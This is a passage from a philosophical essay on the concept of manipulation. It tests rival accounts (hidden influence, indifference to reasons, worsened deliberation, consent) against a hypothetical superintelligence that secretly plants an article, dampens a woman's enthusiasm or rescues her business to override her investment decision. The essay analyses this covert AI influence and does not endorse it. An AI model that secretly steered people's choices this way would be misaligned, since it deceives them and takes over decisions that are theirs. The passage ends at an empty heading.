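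Gorin's recovering alcoholic presumably thinks she should refuse the drink but drinks it anyway, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, and concludes that trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. If so, strong but resistible pressure can be manipulative because the target could have done what she thought best and did not. His account may not cover the sulking friend, though, if giving in to him was sensible.

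Susser and colleagues reply that an inner struggle of this kind proves the final choice was the person's own. But they also hold that a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint makes the decision himself, without concluding that the robber left his freedom of choice intact. Similarly, the alcoholic can have made the final choice herself and still have a complaint about how her colleague influenced it. Susser and colleagues might accept this and say that he put her under open pressure, which is wrong but is not manipulation. That would make the dispute partly verbal, and it would mean that people can suffer a loss of control much like the one the hidden-influence account describes even when nothing is hidden from them.

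Whether someone can resist also depends on how much of the influence one counts. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the tempter offers his colleague a drink on each of 250 working days, and that each time she has a 1% chance of accepting, whatever happened on the other days. She can easily refuse any one offer, but the chance that she accepts at least once is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

She could have resisted the offer she accepted, and she accepted it for a bad reason. But by repeating the offer over a year, he found a way to make her drink that was very likely to succeed. Susser and colleagues would have to say whether the single offer or the whole year matters. A child who nags for a phone also relies on many requests being more likely to succeed than one.

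### If the target finds out

Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. It starts from his objection that, on Susser and colleagues' account, the car salesman's tactic no longer counts as manipulation if the buyer sees through it.

On the hidden-influence account, whether someone was manipulated can depend on luck. Suppose a salesman uses the same flattering pitch on two buyers, but the second has overheard him rehearsing it. The account implies that he manipulated only the first, though he did the same thing to both. Klenk also complains that the account gives no guidance about a buyer who very nearly noticed.

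The comparison with a gunman whose target ducks already answers Klenk's other two worries, that the account implies victims are to blame for not noticing and that it encourages governments to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining manipulators. The argument from luck would also count against many ordinary words for influence, because whether they apply depends on how the target responds. A barrister can give the same speech to two juries and persuade only one, because a member of the other knows about ballistics. Nobody concludes from this that persuasion has nothing to do with changing people's minds. People also use "manipulate" in both ways. Someone who says "he tried to manipulate me, but I saw through it" treats manipulation as something that can fail, while someone who calls a sales pitch manipulative is criticising the attempt, whether or not it worked.

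Even if Klenk's argument succeeded, it would show only that manipulation doesn't require successful concealment. Someone could accept that and still hold that every manipulator tries to hide something, so the argument would not show that manipulation can be open.

### Attempts and victims

Klenk considers redefining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. The salesman would then have manipulated both buyers, regardless of the second buyer's luck. Klenk correctly objects that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject such a definition. He also thinks it would weaken the popular inference from a rise in hidden influence online to a rise in manipulation. This second objection is hard to follow, because a company that deliberately and successfully hides its influence has also attempted to hide it.

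Bělohrad had already adopted a definition based on attempts. He compares manipulation with lying, which does not require anyone to believe the lie. In his view, trying to manipulate someone likewise counts as manipulation, even if it fails.

Another possible repair is to separate manipulative action, which depends on the influencer, from being manipulated, which also depends on the target. Susser and colleagues' category of manipulative practices already provides most of this distinction.

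The distinction also matters for the argument about secret correction. Premise 2 is about the person being influenced, since influence can take a decision away from her only if it affects her. If "manipulation" meant the action in premise 1 and its effect on the person in premise 2, the conclusion would not follow. Premise 1 avoids this problem because it concerns influence that works. Klenk's own definition would bring the problem back because, as he says, it covers manipulative action and does not explain what it is to be manipulated.

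Neither repair covers Mike or Gorin's tempter, because neither man tries to hide anything. The case that manipulation can be open therefore depends on examples and intuitions.

### Telling open manipulation from coercion

Critics who deny that manipulation must be hidden lose a simple way to distinguish it from coercion, and Klenk thinks they have overlooked this. Their problem looks much like the defenders' dilemma. If Janice cancels her trip willingly, it is unclear what Mike did wrong, and if she cancels unwillingly, it is unclear why his influence isn't coercion. Open manipulation might then not be a separate kind of influence.

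Klenk answers by defining manipulation through something the manipulator fails to care about. On his 2021 definition, one person acts manipulatively towards another if and only if he:

(a) aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and

(b) disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may know what reasons his target has and want her to act in line with them. A father who gets his small son into a coat by making it a race knows it is cold outside, but he chose the race because it works. Klenk thinks parents often manipulate young children this way and suspects it is often permissible.

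The definition clearly covers Gorin's tempter, who wants his colleague to relapse and does not care whether the colleague sees any reason to drink. Mike is a harder case. Klenk says all his examples count as manipulation, but he does not go through them one by one. In the New York version, Mike thinks it appropriate for Janice to feel guilty about worrying her parents. Their fear gives her some reason to stay at home, though not a very good one, and he tells her about it repeatedly. Under the definition, he is manipulative only if he would have said whatever it took to make her cancel.

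Klenk allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that also involves force and reduces a person's agency. This avoids the problem, because an influence can then be both. But most philosophers start from the idea that manipulation is not coercion, and it is odd to call an armed robber a manipulator.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, draws a more informative contrast with coercion. A threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply, so a coercer has to care whether she sees that reason. A robber needs his victim to believe that he will shoot. Gorin's tempter, however, would be just as pleased if his colleague drank without thinking. The contrast works less well for another of Klenk's examples, a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has cooked. Klenk regards this as a paradigm of manipulation, but it works as the robber's threat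 does, by giving her a strong reason to comply.

### From carelessness to indifference

In 2021 Klenk called this missing concern "carelessness". *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it "negligence" and sets two conditions for avoiding it. The method must reveal reasons to the target, and the influencer must be someone who would have chosen a different method if this one had not. Anyone who fails even one of these conditions manipulates.

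Klenk added the requirement that the method reveal reasons because of an imaginary case in which someone can influence Mr Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so the sender could never be negligent under the other condition, however bad his motives. But for the same reason, the sender also meets the added requirement, so adding it does not solve the problem. The requirement also wrongly counts a teacher as manipulative if she chooses a diagram to help her pupils understand but it only confuses them, because she has not revealed any reasons.

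Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers the word "indifference" to "carelessness", which had made readers think of lazy people, although many manipulators plan with great care. The test is now whether the influencer chose the method in order to reveal reasons. The teacher chose the diagram for that purpose, so she does not count as manipulating.

The 2024 version also covers influence that has a function but that nobody intends. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel can be manipulative even if no employee meant to trap anyone, and so can a recommender system that offers people an extremist video because it will keep them watching. On this view, Zaire's adverts are manipulative if their function is to sell baby products by whatever means work, however well she understands them.

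The definition risks covering far too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, does not normally regard smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service as manipulative. He uses the example against people who define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but it is equally a problem for Klenk's definition, because the smile is not meant to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings will count as manipulative and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. This is consistent, but it makes the word less useful. If a smile and a campaign to make an alcoholic relapse are both manipulative, something else has to explain why only the campaign is vicious. Klenk himself says that it remains a key challenge to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

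Klenk's definition also counts as manipulative some influence that seems to do the target no harm as a decision-maker. Gorin describes a politician who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the most effective way to win votes. Klenk regards her as manipulative, but if her arguments are sound, the voters have decided for good reasons that they could check. If this is manipulation, then manipulation does not always take a decision out of someone's hands, and premise 2 is false as a general claim. Anyone who wants to keep premise 2 therefore needs a narrower definition.

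### Why disclosure is not enough

Premise 1 makes concealment sufficient for manipulation but not necessary, so open manipulation is consistent with it. Still, open manipulation casts doubt on the idea that a superintelligence could avoid manipulating people just by telling them what it was doing. Experiments with defaults have found that people often go along with an influence after learning about it, and the cases in this section suggest that some influences would remain manipulative after disclosure.

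If the superintelligence told the woman that it was dampening her enthusiasm, she would still learn nothing about the business from the dampening. On Klenk's definition, telling her would not make the dampening any less manipulative. The superintelligence could also pressure her without altering her brain, for example by telling her every morning how worried it would be if she invested. She would know what it wanted and why it kept repeating itself, but after a few months she might drop the plan just to stop the messages.

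Influence can also be manipulative when it is well-intentioned. In another of Barnhill's examples, a stubborn patient refuses to take heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of a second heart attack. A nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill classifies this as manipulation even though the medicine is good for him and he almost certainly notices the flirting.

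In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems could not understand what a reason is. A superintelligence would not have this limitation, since it would understand the woman's reasons better than she does. On his view, whether it manipulates her depends on why it chooses one method over another.

This matters even for the article about the failing business. The superintelligence might send it because it would let the woman see that the business was losing money, and would not have sent it otherwise. Or it might compare the rescue, the article and the dampening only by how likely each was to save her money, and find that the article was slightly more likely to do so. She would learn the same facts either way. Under Klenk's definition, only the second choice is manipulative, and telling her who sent the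 article would not change that.

The woman seems to have as much control over her decision in one case as in the other. But she would still have good reason to care which kind of superintelligence she was dealing with, because one that cared only about saving her money would switch to dampening her enthusiasm as soon as that looked more likely to work.

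## Hidden influence that may not be manipulation

Under Premise 1, concealment is sufficient for manipulation when an influence works only because it is hidden. Few philosophers have examined that claim. Klenk sets it aside in a footnote because defenders of the hidden-influence account present concealment as a necessary condition. But the argument about secret correction depends on this claim, so it matters whether people ever hide an influence without manipulating anyone.

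### A nurse nobody notices

Klenk's footnote gives the example of a nurse who assists in an operation. She influences the patient, who simply doesn't attend to her, but she isn't hiding from him or manipulating him.

The hidden-influence account can easily exclude the nurse. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend to hide the influence, and she doesn't. She also acts on the patient's body rather than his decisions. Premise 1 excludes her too, since her work would be just as useful if he watched it.

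The case is harder if the patient is awake under a local anaesthetic and can call off the operation at any time. Just as the surgeon makes the first cut, the nurse asks the patient about his holiday so that he won't think about the knife and panic. She doesn't want him to notice why she is asking, and if he did, he would think about the knife. Her question seems to meet every condition in premise 1, yet many people would just call it good nursing.

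Shlomo Cohen would probably call the nurse's question about Portugal manipulation and see nothing wrong with it. In his 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, he counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social encounter goes smoothly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks social life depends so heavily on such influences that manipulation is not even typically bad. A defender of premise 1 can agree with him, but premise 2 then implies that the nurse took the decision away from the patient, which is a strong claim to make about a question like this.

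### A surprise party

To get a man to his surprise party, his friends tell him they are taking him out for a quiet dinner and ask him to be home by seven to change. This is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because his friends lied to him and a lie defeats assumptions he was entitled to make.

They could try to exclude the party by requiring that the influence exploit a vulnerability. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. But the friends exploit his trust in them, so the party is still manipulation if trust is a vulnerability. If it isn't, many ordinary lies don't exploit a vulnerability either, even though the review classes deception as a kind of manipulation.

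Premise 1 fits this case better than the broader definition. If the man likes parties, he would have come home at seven even if he had known about this one, so his decision didn't depend on the secrecy, which protected the surprise. If he hates parties and would have stayed at the office to avoid it, then his friends got him home only by hiding the party from him, and it no longer sounds wrong to say they manipulated him.

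Games are a better counterexample. A striker pretends to shoot left and shoots right, and the goalkeeper dives the wrong way only because he didn't see through the feint. The Encyclopedia entry mentions trickery in games as something that may not be wrong, without denying that it is manipulation. A defender of premise 1 can say the same, though she would then have to accept that the striker overrode the goalkeeper's agency. Perhaps in some weak sense he did. But if overriding someone's agency can be that innocent, the conclusion that a superintelligence's secret correction overrides human agency is a much weaker objection to such correction.

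### A placebo the patient asked for

A woman wants to give up sleeping pills. She knows she would lie awake on her first night without one, so she asks her doctor to replace them with dummy pills sometime in the next two months and not to tell her when. After the switch, she decides each night not to ask for a stronger dose, partly because she doesn't know what she is taking.

In Bovens's terms, the patient knows the type of influence but not the token, meaning the particular instance. Susser and colleagues could say that the doctor hides nothing in the relevant sense, since the patient never assumed that every pill was real. But on a plain reading of their definition, the influence is hidden, because she is unaware of it while it works and the doctor intends her to be.

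The obvious fix is to restrict premise 1 to people who have not consented. This barely weakens the argument about secret correction, because the woman with the savings never consented. But it changes the explanation of why hidden influence is troubling. Susser and colleagues say that it takes away a person's authorship, while the restricted premise suggests that part of the problem is the lack of consent.

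Without the repair, premise 2 would wrongly imply that the doctor has taken decisions away from his patient, when she set up the arrangement to carry out her own decision. Cohen gives a similar example of a person who sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast so that he will hurry out of bed, and counts this as manipulation too. Cohen may be right, but the man hasn't lost control over what he does.

### Hidden help with reasoning

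Suppose a manager who is hiring tends to favour applicants from her old college, although knowing an applicant's college tells her nothing about their ability that she couldn't learn from the rest of the application. Her assistant knows about her preference and deletes the names of the colleges before he prints the applications. If she had known he had done this, she would have looked up the colleges. Instead she compares the applicants' work and hires the best applicant.

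This influence fits premise 1 exactly, since it acts on a decision and works only because she doesn't know about it. Yet its only effect on her reasoning is to remove a bias. Susser and colleagues can't exclude the case by arguing that it improves her decision, because they held that the friends with the calorie articles manipulated the martini lover into a better decision.

The manager might well be furious when she finds out that her assistant decided what she could be trusted to see. Her complaint would be that he overstepped his authority, and she could make it while standing by her choice of candidate, which she made for reasons she weighed and can defend. Sophie Gibert argues that whenever manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. Her view fits this case well, since the manager had a right to see the applications as the applicants wrote them.

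So premise 1 looks false as it stands. Someone who insists that the assistant manipulated the manager can keep premise 1, but will then struggle to defend premise 2, because it is hard to say what authorship the manager has lost. The hidden-influence account would need a condition about what an influence does to a person's reasoning to exclude this case.

### Influence that makes people reason worse

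Robert Noggle supplied such a condition in 1996, when he defined a manipulator as someone who tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for those states. Attention also has an ideal, and people fall short of it when they dwell on something that matters little to the choice. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Noggle defends the broader view that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The assistant prevents a mistake, so he doesn't manipulate.

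Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is narrower. The influence must act directly on a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, and it must make her fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in her self-interest in the case at hand. The friends who threw the party manipulated the man under Noggle's definition, because they deliberately gave him a false belief, but they may not have under Barnhill's, because the false belief about dinner did him no harm.

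Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that worsen a person's deliberation. Chatting with a patient about a holiday is a non-rational way to keep him on the operating table. But if he would otherwise have panicked, it is hard to see how the chat worsened his deliberation.

Moti Gorin locates the fault in the influencer's method. In a 2018 essay he describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and says it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. His politician, who gives sound arguments only because they win votes, can therefore manipulate voters who reason perfectly well. Klenk's indifference account is similar.

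In Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo can therefore condemn even a benevolent manipulator who steers people to the right choice for the wrong reason. He says such a manipulator may be trying to help someone reach her own goal, but still doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

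The woman's excitement about a failing business doesn't suit the situation, and the superintelligence secretly dampens it. On Noggle's and Barnhill's definitions, altering her brain this way seems not to be manipulation, because it brings her emotions closer to the ideal. Noggle could reply that her new indifference doesn't fit her belief that the business is thriving. That is a good reply, but it relies on judging her emotion by her own beliefs rather than by the facts. Renzo can say more simply that she keeps her money without responding to the reason for keeping it. The hidden-influence account directly counts the dampening as manipulation, which gives it an advantage here over any theory based only on whether a person ends up with better attitudes.

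### Whose standard of good reasoning

If manipulation makes people reason worse, we need a standard for what counts as worse. Noggle in 1996 and Claudia Mills in 1995 used the influencer's own standard, so that a manipulator tries to give people what he himself regards as bad reasons or faulty attitudes. Hanna uses the true standard, whatever the influencer believes. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about which standard applies.

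The influencer's standard makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, whether or not it is. The standard also implies that a sincere astrologer who warns a friend against signing a contract under a bad moon is not manipulating her, which seems right. His reason is terrible, but he thinks it is a good one.

Noggle's 1996 definition gives a worse result in the case of Mike, who thought his daughter's guilt about her holiday was appropriate. By his own standard he was correcting her emotions, so on this definition he didn't manipulate her. Nor would a fanatic who whips up a crowd's hatred be manipulating the crowd, if he believes the situation calls for hatred.

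One might require the influencer to consider what is ideal from the other person's point of view. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, finds it unclear how much of this consideration Noggle's account requires. He argues that the account can't both stay neutral on whether the influencer's ideals are valid and provide a plausible and sufficiently definite requirement of this kind. Mike could imagine his daughter's position at length and still conclude that she ought to feel dreadful.

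The true standard of good reasoning avoids these problems, but somebody has to apply it, and in practice it easily becomes the standard of whoever is judging. For example, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales practices they consider manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that the two economists were too quick to infer manipulation when poorer people made choices that the economists thought irrational, and she called this contempt.

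A superintelligence that knows the state of the business would correctly judge that the woman is misinformed, which removes much of the dispute about facts. But its standard could still differ from the true one on how much risk she ought to take. She might prefer a small chance of owning a thriving business to a comfortable pension. If a superintelligence sincerely regarded this preference as an error and "corrected" it, that would not be manipulation by the influencer's standard.

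### The article about the business

The accounts differ most clearly on correction (b), the true article that the superintelligence secretly places where the woman will read it. Under most of the theories that look at reasoning, this is plainly not manipulation. The article replaces her false belief about the business with a true one, and if she keeps her money, she does so because the business is failing, which is an excellent reason.

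A true article can still mislead by what it leaves out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) describes Anna, who is arguing with Bob about abortion. She doesn't mention some facts about fetal development because Bob would take them as evidence against her view, and she thinks he would be wrong to. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes her conclusion but deliberately withholds true information that might lead the other person to the opposite one, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Jurors do have such a reason, because the court tells them that the rules keep some kinds of evidence from them.

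Breakey says that displaying relevant evidence prominently is not rational manipulation, though it may be wrongly paternalistic. By this standard, the article is acceptable if the superintelligence only brings it to the woman's notice. If it also steers her away from news that a famous investor has just bought shares in the business, because she might make too much of it, it is doing what Anna did.

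People often don't have room to mention everything, and Breakey accepts this as an excuse for omissions in a short exchange. He thinks it stops being a good excuse over long or repeated ones. A superintelligence could use it after sending someone a single article, but not after choosing her reading for forty years and always leaving out the facts that might lead her astray.

Cohen's theory doesn't give a simple answer here. He argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation, and that people recognise it by how closely an influence resembles operating a person like a machine. The resemblance is stronger when the influencer intends to operate the person this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological weaknesses, isn't transparent, affects her in ways she doesn't want, or departs from what one would expect in the situation. The article is sent secretly,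 and the reader would hardly expect such a sender. But it exploits no obvious weakness, and she would presumably welcome its effect.

| Account | Is placing the article manipulation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues' main definition | Yes | The superintelligence deliberately hides an influence on her decision |
| Premise 1 | No | The article would work as well if she knew who had sent it |
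| Covert persuasion that exploits a vulnerability | Probably not | It supplies missing information; the answer changes if using her ignorance counts as exploiting it |
| Noggle | No | It corrects a mistake and induces none |
| Barnhill | No | Her beliefs come closer to the ideal, and she benefits |
| Hanna | No | Evidence is a rational means, and it improves her deliberation |
| Gorin | Depends on the method | No, if the superintelligence chose the article for the good reason it contains; yes, if it would have sent anything that worked |
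| Renzo | No | It helps her respond to her reasons, and she acts on the right one |
| Cohen | Borderline | It is secret and unexpected, but it exploits no clear weakness |
| Breakey | No, if the selection is fair | Drawing attention to relevant evidence is not suppressing evidence |

The verdicts differ because the accounts treat the woman's ignorance of where the article came from differently. For Susser and colleagues, her ignorance is enough to make the influence manipulative, because she can't take account of an influence she doesn't know about. For Noggle, Hanna and Renzo, it matters only if it makes her worse at deciding whether to invest. Whether the business is losing money doesn't depend on who sent the article, so she can decide well without knowing the sender.

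The hidden-influence account can still be useful, because an influencer can fail to respect someone's judgment without impairing it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and names covert influence as one example. This disrespect may best explain the hiring manager's anger. But if disrespect is enough for manipulation, premise 2 no longer follows easily, since a person can be treated disrespectfully and still make up her own mind.

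### Consent and later approval

Perhaps the definitions matter less than whether the person accepts the influence. The clearest form of acceptance is actual consent beforehand. Consent works in the sleeping pill case because the patient knew what the doctor would do, roughly when, and why. It would work much less well if she had ticked a box agreeing to "helpful interventions", or if the doctor had secretly influenced her into agreeing.

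Without actual consent, one can ask what the person would have agreed to. Sarah Buss denies that an autonomous person would refuse all manipulation. Her main example is courtship, which often involves a good deal of manipulation and which people would be sorry to lose. If Buss is right, someone's willingness to accept an influence doesn't show that it isn't manipulation, because the person may simply not object to manipulation of that kind. Her critics can reply that the manipulation lovers would accept is not the wrongful sort.

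Later approval is easier to get but harder to interpret. If the woman finds out about the article after the business collapses, she will probably be grateful. But people who have just avoided losing their savings tend to judge the method generously. Her gratitude is some evidence of what she valued all along, but it can't make the decision hers if it wasn't hers when she made it.

The difficulty is worst when the influence itself produces the approval. Suppose the superintelligence dampens the woman's enthusiasm for the business and later tells her so. She shrugs, because she no longer cares about it. Her approval is sincere, but the dampening removed the feelings that would have made her object.

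Ignoring every approval that an influence helped to produce would be too strict. A child who hated piano lessons may later be glad of them because they taught her to love music. The article also produces approval, by telling the woman something that makes her glad she read it. Her approval counts if she would have disapproved had the influence been bad.

Some invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that, before hearing from the woman, we think it equally likely that an intervention was justified or unjustified. After reading an article she approves 90% of the time if it was justified, and 15% of the time if it wasn't, because she can check the facts and complain. Her approval then raises the probability that it was justified to:

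0.90 / (0.90 + 0.15) ≈ 86%

After the dampening, she approves 95% of the time whether or not the business was sound, because she is equally indifferent in both cases. Her approval is therefore no evidence that it was sound, and the probability stays at 50%.

### What she would choose with better information

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to one another. He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and enough time to consider it. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's actual approval or on what, if anything, the AI intended.

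The article passes because it leads the woman towards the choice she would presumably make with full information, which is to keep her money. If she would still invest out of loyalty to the founder when fully informed, a one-sided article that frightened her off would fail, even if every word were true.

Tarsney's definition covers only statements, so it doesn't apply to the dampening. If someone extended it to all influence, the dampening would count as non-manipulative, just as the article does, because both lead to the same choice. Under this standard, only the resulting choice matters, not how the influence produced it. That may be sensible for a regulator who has to assess millions of AI-written messages, but it can't show that the woman made the decision herself.

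One could instead ask whether she would endorse the *method* under semi-ideal conditions. She might well accept the article and refuse the dampening, which seems a better result. But her answer may depend on whether we imagine her before or after the dampening. If we give her full information afterward, she may still not mind, because information doesn't restore a feeling that someone has taken away. The test has to start from the woman as she was before the superintelligence influenced her, and that is hard to establish if the superintelligence has been adjusting her feelings since childhood.

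## Agency when every option stays open

Premise 2 is that manipulation takes a decision out of a person's hands even when it removes no option. This needs its own defence, however the dispute about definitions ends. The woman with the savings can still invest after the superintelligence has dampened her enthusiasm, so if she has lost anything, it must be something other than an option.

### Counting options

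Some philosophers measure freedom by what a person could do. Isaiah Berlin compared options to doors and held that a person's freedom depends on how many are open to her and where they lead, not on whether she walks through them. Ian Carter and Hillel Steiner developed this idea into theories that count the actions nobody prevents a person from performing. By that standard, dampening the woman's enthusiasm does not reduce her freedom. Rescuing the business even increases it, because she can now buy into a company with a future.

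Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires more than an adequate range of options. It also requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, and independence from the will of others. Coercion reduces a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If someone frightens a voter with invented crime figures, the voter may still have ten candidates to choose from but be badly placed to choose among them.

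Raz also held that coercion and manipulation symbolically express disregard or even contempt for a person, whatever their actual consequences. This helps explain why people resent manipulation that did them no harm, but it doesn't support premise 2, because someone can treat a woman with contempt without taking a decision away from her.

If an option is something a person could do if she chose to, a promise to leave every option open is also weaker than it sounds. Keith Lehrer raised a problem for definitions of this kind in the 1960s. He imagined being offered red sweets that he cannot bring himself to choose, because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so taking one counts as an option, although in an obvious sense he can't do it. A device that stopped the woman from ever choosing to invest would likewise leave investing "open". So a defender of secret correction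 has to show both that the woman's options remain open and that she can still choose between them for herself.

### Three ways to override a decision

To override someone's agency might mean to *replace* her decision, to *tilt* the way she makes it, or to *disconnect* it from its result.

If a neuroscientist directly triggered the brain activity that makes up a man's decision to resign, her decision would replace his, even though he would write the resignation letter himself.

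Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, borrows an example from Eric Cave that illustrates tilting. A man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway there, he sets off her buried compulsion to check the stove. She turns back and they miss the play, as he intended. Nobody else made the decision to turn back, but a compulsion largely replaced the judgment she had used when she decided to go.

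Gorin also describes Ms Jackson, who is ninety, has about six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that doesn't threaten her life. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her feelings, so he tells her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, and she turns the treatment down. His wording influenced her decision, but Gorin remarks in a note that she didn't really refuse anything, because the doctor was never going to give her the treatment. Her decision would have had no effect on the outcome even if he had given her the figures both ways and she had refused after careful thought.

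Replacing a person's decision destroys her authorship of it, because her own reasons no longer determine it. Tilting the decision reduces her authorship, while disconnecting it leaves her authorship intact. Disconnection still damages agency, because agency includes acting on a decision as well as making it. Rescuing the business doesn't affect how the woman decides, so if it overrides anything, it must do so by disconnecting her decision.

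Most of the cases Susser and colleagues discuss involve tilting, although they describe the manipulator as displacing the person who decides, which sounds like replacement. Massimo Renzo's account also fits tilting better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator exploits someone's capacity to respond to reasons without extinguishing it. When a salesman invents a rival buyer, for example, the trick works only because the customer can reason, sensibly enough, that she had better sign today.

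So premise 2 is literally true only of replacement, which is rare outside thought experiments. A defender of the premise can say at most that ordinary manipulation makes the person's own reasons determine less of the decision than they otherwise would. That is a small loss of agency, and "override" is a strong word for it.

### Choosing under influences nobody sees

Sarah Buss disputes even the smaller loss, writing that when people ought not to manipulate or deceive one another, "this has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". A manipulator typically relies on his target to make a choice, so he can hardly have taken the choice away. His influence may be hidden from her, but unseen causes affect every choice, and if they destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have had it. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot tend to get a few extra votes, and hungry shoppers buy more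 food.

Buss grants that manipulation can keep a person from governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation. The Encyclopedia entry suggests that her critics could build on this. False beliefs make someone less able to achieve her chosen ends, and that is plausibly a loss of autonomy in some sense.

Suppose a driver has a bad map. If the printer was careless, she is merely lost. But if an innkeeper redrew the map so that every road leads to his inn, he has decided where she will spend the night, although she made every turn herself. Buss is right that the driver chose, but the innkeeper's reasons explain where her choices took her. The example supports a complaint against liars, but it gives the woman with the savings no complaint about the true article, because the article corrects her beliefs.

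### Good reasoning in a manipulator's hands

Gorin objects that manipulation can leave a person's reasoning intact. He argues against the common view that a manipulator always bypasses or subverts someone's rational capacities, roughly her ability to assess her beliefs and options and act on the result. He considers increasingly broad meanings of "subvert" and gives a counterexample to each.

In the narrowest sense, the manipulator actively interferes with the person's reasoning, as in the stove case. But Ms Jackson's doctor didn't create the flaw he used, which is that people react differently to the same figure when it is worded differently.

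A wider meaning is that the manipulator stops a person's reasoning from serving her own ends. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who uses the same trick of wording to get a severely depressed patient to make a decision that her considered judgment supports but that she finds hard to make while ill. He counts this as manipulation, though he sees nothing wrong with it.

On the widest meaning, the manipulator leads her away from what she really has reason to do. Gorin's counterexample is a man who plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout, even though she had good reason to trust him and made good decisions on his advice.

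The planned lie is awkward for premise 2 because it seems to satisfy premise 1. The listener would not have trusted the man if she had known his plan, so his effort to win her trust worked only because he hid the plan. If both premises are true, he manipulated her and so took a decision away from her, even though she reasoned well.

A defender should ask which decision he took from her. When she acted on his arguments, she would have done the same whoever had made them, so those decisions were hers. Her decision to trust *him* rested on a false idea of why he was being honest, and it turned out well only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. That is a real defect in how she decided. But nobody thinks a stopped clock takes a decision away from the person who reads it, so the defender has to add that it matters whether somebody stopped the clock on purpose.

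### Unnoticed causes and unnoticed plans

The same addition would answer Buss, because a manipulator, unlike the order of names on a ballot, has a plan. In the debate about free will, *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) identifies a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. Such views have to explain why the other agent matters if a cause without intentions could have had the same effect on the person.

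In *Autonomous Agency and Social Psychology*, Eddy Nahmias compares autonomous people to well-governed nations. Just as good governments make their laws openly, without undue influence from covert factions, autonomous people form their principles consciously, without undue influence from unconscious forces. On this comparison, a hidden bias can undermine self-government much as a hidden conspirator can.

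One reason to fear the conspirator more is that he adapts. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the woman looks into the business herself. If she concludes that it is sound, there is an 80% chance that she will invest. If she concludes that it isn't, there is a 10% chance. Sunny weather might add five points to both figures, but her conclusion would still make a difference of 70 percentage points. Now suppose that a planner wants to stop her and keeps trying new tricks on her feelings, so that he prevents 95% of the investments she would otherwise have made. The difference her conclusion makes falls from 70 points to 3.5:

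(0.05 × 80) − (0.05 × 10) = 3.5

Her own conclusion now has almost no effect on what she does. The weather rarely has that effect, but a phobia of banks might, even if nobody planned it. If the planner only sent her the company's true accounts, she would more often conclude that the business was unsound, but she would still act on her conclusion. So for influences on her feelings, the important question is whether her decision still follows her own assessment. Plans are dangerous because they are effective at breaking that connection.

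Lies are different because they corrupt the assessment on which a person bases her decision. In that case it does seem to matter whether someone planned the influence. A misprint in the newspaper can mislead a reader as badly as a liar can, but nobody would say that the misprint made her next action any less her own. When someone lies to her, he chooses what she will conclude, whatever the facts are. The superintelligence also influences what the woman concludes when it sends her the article, but her new conclusion depends on the state of the business.

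The remaining cases are modest plans that involve no lie, such as the shopkeeper's mood-lifting lamp. If the lamp moves a shopper no more than sunshine would, his decision is as much his own as it would have been on a sunny day. But with the lamp, he can complain to the shopkeeper and ask for his money back, which shows that the shopkeeper may have wronged him and may share responsibility for the purchase. The shopper has lost some of what Raz calls independence, but the decision is still his.

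### Someone else's values

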